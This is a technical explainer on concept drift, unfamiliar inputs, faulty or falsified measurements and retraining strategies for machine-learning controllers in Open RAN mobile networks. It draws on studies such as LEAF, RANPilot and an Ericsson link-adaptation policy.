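The opening of a new carrier is hard to classify for a model whose only input is the last 72 hours of traffic. For example, if an existing carrier usually has 100 units of traffic at a certain hour and a new carrier takes 40% of it, the existing carrier's traffic falls to 60 units.

In the first hour after the opening, the input is an ordinary three-day history from before the change. The same history used to be followed by 100 units and is now followed by 60, so this is concept drift. Over the next three days, the history mixes old and new levels. Few such mixtures appeared in training, so the inputs have drifted as well.

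Once 72 hours have passed, the whole history is at the new level, but this is still concept drift as well as input drift, because P(y|x) has changed. In the training data, three days at 60 units on a carrier that usually had 100 probably meant a holiday weekend, and traffic returned to 100 when people went back to work. After the opening, the same three days are followed by another day at 60. This would be input drift alone if the training data had contained long periods at the lower level for the same reason, because each hour would then follow from the previous ones as before.

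Suppose, for example, that a simple forecaster has learned to predict the average of the last hour's traffic and the usual level for that hour. When the last hour had 60 units and the usual level was 100, it predicts 80. That forecast was sensible when traffic tended to recover, but it is 20 units too high now that traffic stays at 60. The error will continue as long as the model keeps the old level in its parameters, even though all its input comes from after the opening.

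The Orange results are consistent with this explanation. On at least four days of the week after the update, the models' inputs contained only traffic from after the opening, yet WAPE was about as high as in the week of the update. But the smaller denominator would also keep WAPE high, so the results cannot confirm the explanation.

The classification also depends on what the model receives as input. Let c be the number of carriers open in the same direction at the site. The relation that the model learns is an average over the possible values of c:

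P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, c) × P(c|x), summed over c

If a missing variable c affects both the input x and the outcome y, a change in c can change P(y|x) even though P(y|x, c) stays the same. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) call this confounder drift in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*. In their medical example, sicker patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the mix of mild and severe cases changes, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes too, although the treatment works exactly as before.

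If a model receives c as an input, opening a new carrier could therefore cause only input drift. However, adding c would not have helped the models in the Orange test, because each one learned from a single carrier before the opening and had little or no chance to learn the effect of changing c. A model trained on many sites, some of which had gained carriers, might learn this effect, but Boiano and colleagues did not try this. Orange's planning records list a new carrier about three weeks before testing begins, so the operator could supply the new value of c before any traffic moves.

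## Unfamiliar traffic and faulty measurements

A concert at a nearby stadium can cause a forecaster to fail without any drift. It changes the traffic for only one evening, whereas a new carrier changes it for years. The concert produces an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything well represented in the model's training data. The term applies to a single input or situation, not to a stream of inputs over time as drift does.

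Suppose the stadium holds two concerts a year, and engineers train a model on three months that contain neither. Traffic at the next concert will be unfamiliar to the model, but P(x) has not changed, because concerts are no more common than before. With the new housing estate in the earlier example, the inputs drift because busy evenings become more common, but each busy evening resembles many in the training data. Checking one evening at a time would therefore not reveal the drift.

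Familiar measurements can occur in an unfamiliar combination. For example, a long queue, light traffic and a strong signal may each be common in the training data but never occur together, because a slice with light traffic and a strong signal soon clears its queue. If one report contains all three, either something new has happened in the cell or a measurement is wrong.

### Why the model still produces an action

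A neural network accepts any list of numbers of the right length. In a policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions, the network scores each available action, and the software either takes the one with the highest score or draws one at random with probabilities based on the scores. The policy therefore always selects an action, however strange the input, unless engineers add a separate way for it to choose no action.

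The scores are also a poor guide to whether the action is sound. Many policies turn scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) ÷ Σ e^(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of action i. If two actions score 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73%. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, so their scores can keep growing in proportion to the input far beyond the range of the training data. If a load five times as large raises the scores to 10 and 5, the first action's probability rises to 99.3%, although the training data contained no such load.

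The outputs of other networks level off instead as their inputs grow. *A Comparative Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based xApps in O-RAN* (Tsampazi, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) tests slicing policies on an emulator. These policies use the hyperbolic tangent, a function whose output always lies between −1 and 1. Once most of a network's neurons are close to those limits, crowds five times and fifty times the usual size can lead to almost the same split of resource blocks.

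### Why policies overfit

A policy overfits when it learns patterns that hold in its training cells but not elsewhere. Demirel and colleagues attribute this mainly to training in fixed environments. Link adaptation, which they study, is an example. Researchers often simulate "full-buffer" traffic, in which every user always has data waiting. Neighbouring cells then use the whole frequency band all the time, so interference is stable and a slightly old report of signal quality is still reliable. Most real traffic comes in bursts, and interference rises and falls with it. Training only on full-buffer traffic therefore teaches a policy little about how quickly a report can become misleading.

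Speed has a similar effect. At 3.5 GHz, radio conditions can change substantially when a phone moves half a wavelength, or about 4 cm. A slow walker covers that distance in about 64 milliseconds, and a train passenger at 200 km/h covers it in less than 1 millisecond. A policy trained on walkers will probably rely on the passenger's reports for too long. Load and traffic mix can also differ from those in training. Polese and colleagues examined this by changing the traffic profile on their emulated network.

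Training on live data does not remove the problem. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Open RAN data, notes that operators try only a narrow range of settings in live networks to avoid harming service. Recorded data therefore contains few examples of other settings. It also contains few examples of rare events, such as sudden jumps in delay.

### How Ericsson broadened the training

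In an Ericsson study published in 2025 and revised in January 2026, Demirel and colleagues made the fullest attempt in these sources to overcome overfitting. They wanted a single link-adaptation policy that would work in unfamiliar cells without further training, an ability called zero-shot generalization. A single policy is easier to manage than thousands of policies trained and maintained for individual cells, but any weakness in it affects every cell.

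The team first enlarged the policy's state. It includes slowly changing facts about the serving cell and its strongest neighbours, such as antenna type, bandwidth and transmit power, as well as the type of phone, recent signal reports, recent successes and failures, and the rates used for earlier transmissions. The team expressed some quantities in units that mean the same thing in every cell. For example, the data waiting for a user is measured as the number of maximum-size transmissions needed to send it, so the figure is comparable between a 20 MHz cell and a 100 MHz one.

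The team then used domain randomization, which means varying the simulated network so widely that a policy cannot rely on the peculiarities of one setting. Cell radius ranged from 166 to 1,200 metres, bandwidth from 20 to 100 MHz and transmit power from 20 to 100 watts. The simulations also varied the antennas, the number and speed of users, the share of users indoors, the quality of the phones' receivers and the mix of full-buffer and bursty traffic. For the main results, the team combined 1,500 sets of parameters with 160 random seeds to create 240,000 simulated networks. Each network ran for five seconds of simulated time. The runs totalled just under 14 days and produced about 3 billion training samples.

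Distributed training made this volume practical. Forty copies of the policy each ran 14 simulations in parallel and sent the results to a shared memory. A central program used these results to update the policy and sent the new version to the copies about every five seconds. To vary the data further, each copy chose a different share of its actions at random, from nearly zero to 40%. Together the copies produced about 5,300 samples a second, so 3 billion samples would take six to seven days.

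### Results against the rule

The team tested the policy on five benchmarks and compared the results with the conventional link-adaptation rule, set to accept one failure in ten. The gains in the table come from the smaller training runs used to choose a network design, because those runs have the most precise published figures.

| Benchmark | Simulated network | What was new | Throughput gain over the rule |
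|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | One cell and one phone, at various distances | No interference | About 2% to 5% |
| B2 | Three cells, full-buffer traffic | Combination of settings | 8.5% with 4 antenna elements, 13.0% with 64 |
| B3 | Three cells, bursty traffic | Combination of settings | 8.4% |
| B4 | Three cells, users at 100 to 200 km/h | Most of the speeds | 19.3% |
| B5 | Nine cells, file transfers and chat | Some traffic types | 6.4% |

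The main run had similar results, with gains of about 10% in B2 and 20% in B4. The B4 result is the most encouraging because its users moved faster than any in training, where the top speed was 108 km/h. But the gain also depends on how well the rule performs, and a rule that adjusts only after each success or failure has difficulty with fast movement. B2 and B3 are mild tests of unfamiliar conditions because every individual setting in them had also appeared in training.

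Varied training was not enough by itself. In B1, some smaller networks did worse than the rule at certain distances, as did some networks without layer normalization, a step that keeps a network's internal values in a steady range. Design also mattered in a larger version of B2 with nine cells. A network that learns how much weight to give each neighbouring cell achieved about 30% more throughput there than simpler designs, but it had no clear advantage with three cells.

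The reward also affected the results. The policy received a reward of SE, the data delivered per unit of spectrum, for each success and a penalty of α × n for each failure, where n is the number of attempts to send the packet. With α at zero, the policy chose fast rates despite many failures. This delivered more data per unit of spectrum but lowered throughput. With α at 2, it chose rates that were too slow. Throughput was highest with α near 0.5.

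The team compared values of α and network designs on the same five benchmarks used for the final results. The published gains are therefore probably somewhat higher than the policy would achieve on new benchmarks.

### What "up to 4x" is measured against

The study's most striking claim is that the general policy increased throughput by "up to 4x" in B3 and "2x" in B5 compared with a specialized policy, rather than with the rule. The specialized policy had the same network design and number of training simulations, but it was trained only on full-buffer traffic, based on B2 and B4. The general policy matched it on full-buffer traffic and did better on bursty and mixed traffic.

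"4x" is unlikely to mean four times the throughput, even if the comparison is with the specialized policy. The general policy's throughput was about 8% above the rule's in B3, so a policy with a quarter of that throughput would have been more than 70% below the rule. The figure probably compares the two policies' gains over the rule, for instance 8% and 2%. If so, the general policy delivered about 6% more data than the specialized one in B3 and about 3% more in B5.

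B1 shows how a policy can fail on an unfamiliar input. Close to the mast, the specialized policy did not respond to the nearly ideal radio conditions and chose a lower rate than the phone could have received. Its throughput fell below the rule's, while the general policy's stayed 2% to 5.5% above the rule's at every distance. The low rate wasted capacity but did not cut anyone off. An unfamiliar input could equally lead a policy to choose too high a rate.

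All of these tests, which the team describes as transfer between simulated environments, used training and test networks from the same 5G simulator, with the same 3.5 GHz carrier frequency. If the simulator misrepresents real radio conditions, the same error affects both training and testing, so the benchmarks cannot detect it. All five benchmarks also used one type of phone receiver, although the team names the variety of phones as a main reason generalization is hard. The team proposes training on data from live base stations to narrow the gap between simulation and reality, but reports no such training.

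### The limits of randomization

Demirel and colleagues describe three difficulties with domain randomization. One is that the number of possible networks grows exponentially with the number of parameters that engineers vary. Adding a parameter with five values, for example, would multiply the number of possible networks by five. The ranges in this study allow more than a million combinations, and the main run sampled 1,500 of them.

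Unlimited randomization can also create networks that could not exist, and training on them misleads the policy. The team therefore recommends that experts limit what the simulator may produce. One network it considers unrealistic is a cell with a radius of 100 metres and hundreds of phones. But a stadium can put hundreds of phones that close to an antenna, and the study's training networks had at most 110 users. Such limits may therefore also exclude the rare crowds for which an operator most needs a reliable policy.

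Finally, training on very varied simulated networks can be unstable, because rewards differ so much between networks that the policy may never converge or may lose what it learned earlier. The team suggests starting with simple, similar networks and gradually adding harder and more varied ones, an approach called curriculum learning.

### Missing and late reports

An input can also be unfamiliar because a measurement is wrong, even if the radio network is behaving normally. Varied training helps in such cases only if it included similar faults.

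When a report is missing, the software has to substitute a number. Zero is a dangerous choice for a queue. In the experiments by Tsampazi and colleagues, the median queue of the low-delay slice was zero bytes in every configuration, so a substituted zero would look like normal service. A policy might then take blocks away from a slice whose queue was growing. Repeating the last reading also hides a growing queue. If reports stop when the queue is at 1 Mbit and it then grows by 4 Mbit every second, after ten seconds the model still receives 1 Mbit, but the queue is at 41 Mbit.

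Demirel and colleagues instead mark missing information. When a signal report is older than a time limit W, the software replaces it with −1, a value that no real report can have. This would not work for the record of successes and failures, where −1 already stands for a failure, so those entries fade towards zero:

h̃ = h × (1 − age ÷ W)

Here h is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. If W is 10 milliseconds, a failure from 4 milliseconds ago counts as −0.6, and one from more than 10 milliseconds ago counts as 0. Training has to include such values, or the marker becomes an unfamiliar input. None of the five benchmarks isolates the effect of missing reports, so they do not show how well this method works.

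An operator can detect gaps by counting reports, since the xApp subscribes to them at a fixed interval. The operator can also look for readings that stay exactly the same for longer than they would under real traffic.

Late reports give the policy outdated measurements. In the earlier example of a ten-second surge, the queue grows by 4 Mbit a second, so a report that arrives one second late understates it by 4 Mbit. After the surge, the queue shrinks by 2 Mbit a second, so a report with the same delay overstates it by 2 Mbit. The policy therefore adds blocks too late and then keeps them too long.

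The state can also combine measurements of different ages. A current traffic figure and an old queue length may together describe a situation that never occurred in the cell. Mayhoub and colleagues recommend aligning measurements in time before a model uses them and recording when and where each one originated. With reliable timestamps, the operator can reject reports that are too old for a given decision. A half-second-old report may be recent enough for dividing blocks among slices, but it is too old for link adaptation.

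*Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers deliberately exposed xApps to delays and losses and found them fragile.

### Readings that change scale

A software update can change what a measurement means while its name stays the same. Throughput might be reported in megabits per second instead of kilobits, or an average over active users might become an average over all connected users. Mayhoub and colleagues describe similar mismatches between vendors, which may define the same KPI differently or report it at different intervals. An operator could therefore face the same problem when it replaces one vendor's base stations with another's.

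A very large change of scale, such as a thousandfold drop in reported traffic, is easy to catch because it falls outside any plausible range. Smaller changes can do more harm. Suppose an update halves the reported traffic of a slice that carries 16 Mbit/s. The forecaster then predicts 8 Mbit/s, and the usual rule adds a margin of one eighth and reserves 9 Mbit/s. The real queue grows by 7 Mbit every second, and the slice exceeds its 0.1-second delay limit after about 0.13 seconds.

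A test for out-of-distribution inputs could miss a fault that halves traffic readings, because a reading of 8 Mbit/s may be familiar from quieter hours. Over days, however, the readings clearly drift, even though users have not changed their behaviour. The forecaster may also appear accurate, because the traffic figures that engineers use to check it are halved too.

The operator can check the reported traffic against an independent count, such as the data that crosses the link between the site and the core network. It can also compare many cells. If traffic halves in hundreds of cells within minutes of their updates, a change in the measurement is far more likely than a change in demand.

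### Falsified reports

Someone who gains control of a base station, or of its connection to the RIC, could send false measurements. In *KPI Poisoning*, Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues (2025) assessed the danger to six uses of the RIC and rated it highest for energy saving and for traffic steering, which decides which cell serves each phone. False measurements could lead an xApp to switch off cells that people need, or to move phones to cells with worse connections. The team based these ratings on argument and did not measure the effect on service.

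There is some experimental evidence of such effects. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) summarises earlier work on an xApp that identifies radio interference. Manipulated inputs made the xApp markedly less accurate, which reduced the network's throughput and capacity.

As a defence, Alimohammadi and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise false readings from how a phone's KPIs changed over time. They collected three hours of data from 50 phones and three base stations on a commercial emulator and falsified part of it. The detector caught between 62% and 99% of the false readings. It did best when the falsification was large and when it had a longer series of readings. It labels suspicious reports before they reach an xApp, which must then handle them.

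Each check took 40 to 50 milliseconds, which the team considers fast enough for the RIC's near-real-time tier. A check of that length would fit easily into a half-second loop, but not into the tier's fastest loops of 10 milliseconds.

Detecting false readings does not protect against other interference, such as tampering with an xApp, so the multi-layer framework from Alimohammadi and colleagues also inspects messages from base stations and checks that each running xApp still matches a trusted record. The operator sets in advance how the system responds to an alarm. On a testbed that combined an open-source RIC with an emulated network, the framework added less than 80 milliseconds of delay with 500 phones.

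False alarms could limit the value of such detectors. In a network of 50 phones that each reported once a second, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine readings would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. A real crowd could trigger more false alarms, because its readings would also differ from the normal pattern, and *KPI Poisoning* reports no test with a genuine surge. If the xApp discarded the flagged reports, it would lose data about the cell just as the crowd arrived. Before discarding them, the operator could check whether neighbouring cells and the site's link to the core network show the same rise in traffic.

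## Why retraining can fail, and how long recovery takes

Operators usually respond to drift by retraining the model on recent data at regular intervals. This assumes that recent data resemble future traffic more closely than older data do, that the new model keeps whatever was still useful in the old one, and that enough recent data exist when the operator needs them. Any of these assumptions can be false. If recent data are scarce, the operator has to run a poorly fitting model while collecting more.

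### Retraining on a schedule

In *LEAF*, Liu, Bronzino and colleagues (2023) tested regular retraining on a mobile operator's records from January 2018 to March 2022. The paper describes the operator only as a major US carrier, but three of the researchers work at Verizon. The records cover 4G base stations in and around a large city. The number of stations grew to 898 over the period, and each reported 224 KPIs a day.

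The models forecast six of these KPIs 180 days ahead because operators need about that long to plan and install extra capacity. The study therefore concerns capacity planning and is only indirect evidence about models that reassign resource blocks every second.

The comparison below uses CatBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. The team trained one model on 14 days of data from mid-2018 and never updated it. They retrained the others at a fixed interval on the latest 14 days of data. They measured root mean squared error, which gives large errors much more weight than small ones, and divided it by the KPI's range. The table shows how much retraining raised or lowered the average error.

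| Interval | Retrainings | Traffic volume | Peak users | Throughput | Connection set-ups | Dropped-call rate | Voice-gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 169 | −40% | −55% | −27% | −48% | +48% | 0% |
| 30 days | 39 | −31% | −44% | −21% | −40% | −1% | +3% |
| 90 days | 13 | −17% | −16% | −19% | −27% | +8% | +42% |
| 180 days | 6 | −12% | 0% | −15% | −19% | −4% | +76% |
| 365 days | 3 | −2% | −5% | −11% | −12% | −6% | +6% |

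Retraining lowered the error for the first four KPIs, and weekly retraining lowered it most. But weekly retraining raised the error for the dropped-call rate by 48%, and retraining every 180 days raised the error by 76% for the voice-gap ratio, which measures gaps between a call's voice packets.

Liu and colleagues link the difference to how much each KPI varies. The standard deviation is 0.8 times the mean for traffic volume, 2.5 times for the dropped-call rate and 8.5 times for the voice-gap ratio. Traffic volume is similar from one fortnight to the next, but a fortnight of voice gaps may contain a huge burst or none. On the 180-day schedule, a model trained during a burst will probably keep predicting bursts until it is replaced six months later.

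The sizes of these increases are uncertain. A later table in the paper reports 90-day retraining with the same method and the same growing set of stations, but there the error for the voice-gap ratio falls by 3% instead of rising by 42%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, and the later table omits the 7-day and 180-day intervals. For traffic volume, the two tables differ by less than three percentage points. The evidence that retraining helps with steady KPIs is therefore fairly solid, but the results for the two most erratic KPIs mainly show that retraining can either reduce or increase the error.

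### When older data are a better guide

Recent data can be a poor guide for retraining when a change in traffic is temporary, as it was during the Covid lockdown of 2020. Without retraining, a CatBoost model's error for traffic volume rose from 0.102 before the lockdown to 0.136 in April 2020. By October its average error had fallen to 0.089, because traffic had moved back towards the pattern in its training data. A model retrained in May on the previous two weeks would have learned the lockdown pattern just before it began to fade.

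Newer training data led to higher error during the lockdown itself. A model trained on data from around 1 January 2019 had an error of 0.169, 27% higher than the 0.133 of a model trained on data from around 1 July 2018. Liu and colleagues conclude that lockdown traffic happened to resemble the older sample more. Traffic is also unusual in the fortnight around New Year, so the difference may be due as much to the holidays as to the age of the data.

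A longer training window did not prevent drift either. When the team varied the window from one week to a year, the average error for traffic volume stayed between 0.114 and 0.115. Two weeks of data were enough, and training on them was 18 times faster than training on a year's worth.

Long-range forecasts also rely on old data, even when the model is retrained every week. To learn how traffic develops over 180 days, a model needs examples whose outcomes are already known, so its newest training inputs are 180 days old. It then applies what it learned to a period that ends 180 days from now.

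A fixed schedule also doesn't adjust to when the network changes. If a new carrier opens the day after a monthly retraining, the old model runs for another 29 days. If the carrier opens three days before the retraining, the new model learns mostly from the old traffic, which fills 11 of the 14 training days. The Orange study found carriers opening throughout the year, so no single retraining date suits every cell.

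### Retraining where the errors are

Liu and colleagues' method, LEAF (Local Error Approximation of Features), replaces only part of the training data. It starts when a statistical test called KSWIN detects a change in the model's errors.

LEAF then looks for the conditions in which the model forecasts poorly. It shuffles each input in turn and measures how much worse the forecasts become, which shows how much the model relies on that input. Inputs that rise and fall together form a group, and the most important one represents the group. LEAF sorts the latest data by the value of this input into bins with equal numbers of samples and calculates the error in each bin.

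In early 2022, the errors in predicting traffic volume were concentrated among stations with heavy past traffic. In one range of past volume, these errors were more than ten times as large as in the training data. Above a certain volume, the training data contained no examples. The worst 5% of errors came mostly from suburban stations, where people had changed their movements after the winter break.

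LEAF next removes old training samples from the bins with large errors, a step the team calls forgetting, and keeps old samples from the bins where the model still works. It then over-samples by drawing new samples mainly from the bins with large errors.

Suppose four bins have errors of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. If the number of new samples from each bin is proportional to its error, the last bin supplies 60% of the new samples. For erratic KPIs the team used the cube of the error, which would raise that share to about 96%. This concentrates training on the worst region but risks neglecting the others.

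Liu and colleagues compared LEAF with monthly retraining and with triggered retraining, which uses the same KSWIN alarm as LEAF but trains on the latest 14 days of data. The table shows their results for the growing network, along with the earlier weekly figures. "Best LEAF" uses the number of input groups that worked best for each KPI. Brackets show the number of retrainings.

| KPI | Weekly (169) | Monthly (39) | Triggered | LEAF, one group | Best LEAF |
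|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic volume | −40% | −29% | −31% (24) | −32% (37) | −33% (30) |
| Peak users | −55% | −45% | −51% (24) | −46% (24) | −52% (26) |
| Throughput | −27% | −20% | −22% (30) | −23% (27) | −23% (27) |
| Connection set-ups | −48% | −38% | −44% (25) | −44% (26) | −48% (33) |
| Dropped-call rate | +48% | −4% | −7% (7) | −1% (9) | −7% (8) |
| Voice-gap ratio | 0% | −8% | −13% (15) | −2% (13) | −12% (17) |

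These figures don't fully support the paper's claim that LEAF consistently outperforms periodic and triggered retraining. With one input group, LEAF did worse than triggered retraining on four of the six KPIs, in some cases only slightly. The best version of LEAF beat triggered retraining on five, mostly by small margins, but an operator would not know in advance how many groups to use. Weekly retraining, which the team left out of its final comparison, was more accurate than the best version for traffic volume, peak users and throughput, and equally accurate for connection set-ups.

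LEAF's main advantage seems to be that it raises the error less often than monthly or triggered retraining. When the team tested four kinds of model on all six KPIs at a fixed set of 412 stations, monthly retraining raised the error in nine of the 24 combinations, triggered retraining in seven and LEAF in three. With CatBoost, triggered retraining raised the error for the voice-gap ratio by 45% on this set, while LEAF lowered it by 6%. Some of this advantage may come from tuning, because the team searched for the best strength of forgetting and over-sampling, and the fixed set is part of the larger set.

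The other benefit is up to 77% fewer retrainings than on the monthly schedule. Computing time is a small part of that saving. One CatBoost training run took about 114 seconds, so 169 weekly runs would take a little over five hours across more than three years. Checking and releasing each new model probably takes an operator far longer than training it.

### What a model forgets

Training from scratch on two weeks of data discards all older data by design. Engineers can instead continue training the existing model on new data, but this often causes catastrophic forgetting, which *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as the loss of previously acquired knowledge after a model learns something new.

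Forgetting happens because a neural network stores everything it has learned in the same parameters, and each training step adjusts them to reduce the error on the current examples. Suppose a forecaster can predict demand at a stadium on both ordinary evenings and match days, and engineers continue its training through the summer break. The summer data contains no matches, so training does not correct adjustments that make the match-day forecasts worse, and these adjustments accumulate. The forecaster's measured error may fall all summer, but at the first match in September it reserves only enough capacity for an ordinary evening.

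A policy that keeps queues short for months can forget how to clear long ones, because further training uses recent data that contain few long queues.

*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that trained three learning algorithms on four simulated parking tasks in sequence, with 500,000 steps per task. When the task changed from perpendicular to diagonal parking, PPO and Drama improved at the new task but got much worse at the old one. The third algorithm, SAC, trains on a stored sample of past experience called a replay buffer. It maintained its performance on the old task for as long as the buffer held enough examples of that task.

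The experiment suggests checking how far back a network policy's buffer reaches, though it does not show how much such a policy would forget. If a policy receives a report every half-second, a buffer of one million steps holds less than six days of data from one cell. Data from a match played two weeks ago would be gone unless engineers had reserved space for rare events.

Another remedy is elastic weight consolidation, which makes important parameters harder to change. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new data:

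L = L_new + (λ ÷ 2) × Σ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a parameter, θᵢ* is its value after the old task, and Fᵢ is an estimate of how much the old task depends on it. The engineer chooses λ. A large value protects old knowledge but slows new learning. In tests described in *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), this penalty reduced forgetting but did not prevent it, and changing the settings made little difference. According to the paper, most reported successes come from fairly simple supervised tasks, and remedies for forgetting tend to work less well in reinforcement learning.

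Researchers have proposed similar protection for Open RAN controllers. *Task Specific Sharpness Aware O-RAN Resource Management using Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines replayed experience with limits on how much each update can change a policy. *Meta Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Resource Management in O-RAN* (2025) uses one controller for long-term strategy and separate local controllers that react quickly, so that fast local learning is less likely to overwrite the strategy.

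Evidence from deployed controllers is scarce. Lu and colleagues found that Open RAN studies of continual learning deal mainly with classifying traffic and detecting intrusions. Operators also cannot use the size of a network change to predict the damage. According to *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, nobody has yet quantified how forgetting in reinforcement learning depends on the similarity between the old and new tasks.

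### Twenty-nine minutes after a new cell

Retraining requires examples of the new conditions, even if the model forgets nothing it has already learned. *RANPilot*, presented at SIGCOMM 2026, measures how long it takes to gather them. The researchers built a small 5G network with two software-defined radios and ordinary phones, added a cell, and tried to restore two models that had been accurate before the change.

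One model predicted a phone's average throughput over the next two seconds, and a video application used the prediction to choose picture quality. The other detected faults and interference. The team defined downtime as the time from the change until a model reached 95% of the best performance it could achieve on the new network, which kept running during that time.

Continued training took 29 minutes to restore the throughput predictor, and training a new model from scratch took 31. For the anomaly detector, the times were 20 and 21 minutes. Starting from the old models therefore saved one or two minutes. Until the models recovered, videos stalled more often, and the detector misclassified normal interference from the new cell as an attack.

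Of the predictor's 29-minute delay, 25 minutes went on collecting enough useful measurements, so a faster computer could have saved at most four minutes. Only about 8% of the traffic after the change differed clearly from the training data, as measured by maximum cosine similarity, but on that traffic the predictor's error exceeded 10 Mbit/s. At that rate, about 60 of the 750 two-second intervals in 25 minutes would be unfamiliar.

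The same number of examples takes much longer to collect for models that work on longer timescales. For an hourly forecaster on one carrier, collecting 750 new hours of data takes 31 days. If its input is the last 72 hours, as in the Orange study, the first training example containing only traffic from after the change is complete after 73 hours. For a model that forecasts 180 days ahead, the first such example takes at least half a year. Operators can shorten these delays by combining data from many cells, provided the cells have changed in similar ways.

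A busy commercial cell might also supply useful data faster than a testbed with a few phones. The 29 minutes are best read as a measurement of one fast model on one small network.

### Training before the network changes

RANPilot avoids most of the wait by creating training data before a planned change. For example, an operator that intends to add a cell gives the system the new configuration. The system then emulates the future network, retrains the model on the emulated measurements, and fine-tunes it on real measurements once the cell is live.

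The emulator starts from ten minutes of KPIs recorded on the existing network. It replays these recordings for equipment that will stay the same and adapts them to the new layout for equipment that is new or altered. It estimates signal quality from transmit power, distance, obstacles, short-term fading and noise, without tracing every radio path.

It also models congestion on the link between the radio units and the base-station computer. If S is the combined traffic and C is the link's capacity, the probability of losing a packet is:

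P = 1 − e^(−2S/C)

The team based the factor of 2 on measurements. The formula gives a 63% loss on a link at half capacity, which seems very high for a working network, so other operators would need to measure their own links. Most of the predictor's failures had coincided with updates to control rules, so the emulator runs the handover and scheduling rules that will apply after the change.

Ten minutes of emulated data is too little to train a robust model. The team therefore trained a second neural network to continue a series of KPIs realistically, and used it to extend the ten minutes to an hour. They trained this network by meta-learning, which prepares a model to adapt quickly to new cases. For each configuration in a library, the system trains a copy of the network on some of that configuration's data and tests it on the rest. It adds up the test errors across configurations and adjusts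 the original network to reduce the total.

If every configuration in the library always counts equally, the model keeps relearning old ones and adapts poorly to new ones, but if the weight of old ones falls too fast, the model forgets them. The team therefore gives a configuration a weight of 1/n after the system has used it n times.

Once the change is live, the system selects which real measurements to learn from. It compares each short stretch of KPIs with the usual pattern and gives more weight to unusual stretches. Without this selection, the familiar 92% of traffic would dominate the training.

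### How much time this saved

With all three steps, the throughput predictor recovered in 1.7 minutes instead of 29. The time spent collecting data fell from 25 minutes to 7.9 with the emulator, to 2 with the extended data, and to 0.9 with selective tuning.

The most relevant result for resource management is for a reinforcement-learning policy that assigned resource blocks and managed handovers for several phones. The researchers first added a cell. Later they changed the policy's objective from high throughput to smooth video and added each phone's video buffer to the policy's state. The table shows downtime in minutes as they added each step.

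| Model and change | Continued training only | With emulator | With extended data | With selective tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource policy, new cell | 26 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Resource policy, new objective | 21 | 15 | 9 | 3 |
| Anomaly detector, two radio units on one base-station computer | 19.6 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Anomaly detector, two separate cells | 23.7 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 2.4 |

According to the paper's summary, downtime fell by 85% to 94%. The resource policy was at the lower end of that range and took longer to recover than the others, even though a policy that controls resource blocks can do more harm than a detector.

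Preparation shortened the wait and reduced the harm during it. In the case with a shared base-station computer, the old anomaly detector found none of the real faults, while the prepared one was 89% accurate as soon as the change took effect. The throughput predictor also kept video stalls close to the lowest achievable level from the start.

The work is still needed, but it happens earlier, while the old model still fits the network. Extending the data took about 15 minutes per planned change, and emulation took longer as the number of cells and phones grew. This is short compared with the hours or days engineers need to carry out a planned change.

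### Where preparation cannot help

RANPilot works only if the operator knows what will change. The team says that crowds, new obstacles to radio signals and sudden losses of spectrum need other methods. The system also assumes that users will behave much as before, which may not hold if better coverage from a new cell leads people to use their phones more.

Emulation was noticeably less accurate when the researchers moved the system to a site with no previous service, because they had no local recordings. The signal model also leaves out beamforming and large antenna arrays, which many commercial 5G networks use.

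All the results come from one testbed, and the design covers a single base station with one to four cells. It doesn't address city-wide changes, even though an rApp may manage a whole city. The tests also compare learned models only with one another, so they don't show whether a fixed rule would have served users better during the 29 minutes, which an operator with a baseline controller would want to know.

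Engineers can sometimes correct a forecaster's output without retraining the model. *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting* adjusts each forecast using recent errors. In the earlier example of a carrier that lost traffic to a new neighbour, the model kept predicting 80 units when 60 arrived. Subtracting the average error of the last few hours would remove most of that excess on the first day, well before an hourly model could gather enough data to retrain. But after a temporary change ended, the correction would persist for some hours.

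*Multi-grained spatial-temporal feature complementarity for accurate online cellular traffic prediction* (2025) describes a forecaster that makes small updates continually, which limits the damage from a day of misleading data. It switches to larger updates only when its errors move outside their normal range, so that it recovers faster after a lasting change.

### Retrain now or wait

Since retraining costs money and can make a model worse, the operator has to decide when it is worthwhile. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, express the total cost over T periods as:

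C = eN × (α × r + Σ errorₜ)

Here e is the cost of one mistake, N is the number of predictions in a period, r is the number of retrainings, and errorₜ is the model's error rate in period t. The ratio α is the cost of one retraining divided by eN, the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. The cost of retraining includes computing, experts' time and the risk of a bad release.

The formula implies that if training on one more period's data never changes the error rate by more than L, the best schedule retrains at most T − √(α ÷ L) times. For a year of monthly decisions with L at 0.01, the operator should retrain no more than six times if α is 0.36, and not at all if α exceeds 1.21.

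Regol and colleagues tested their method on classification tasks outside telecoms and found that systems that retrain at every detected drift do so far too often when retraining is expensive, because drift detectors don't account for cost. Such systems can work well when retraining is cheap. In *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), a study of forecasts for computer capacity, drift-triggered retraining ran about half as often as monthly retraining and gave more accurate forecasts for some but not all machines.

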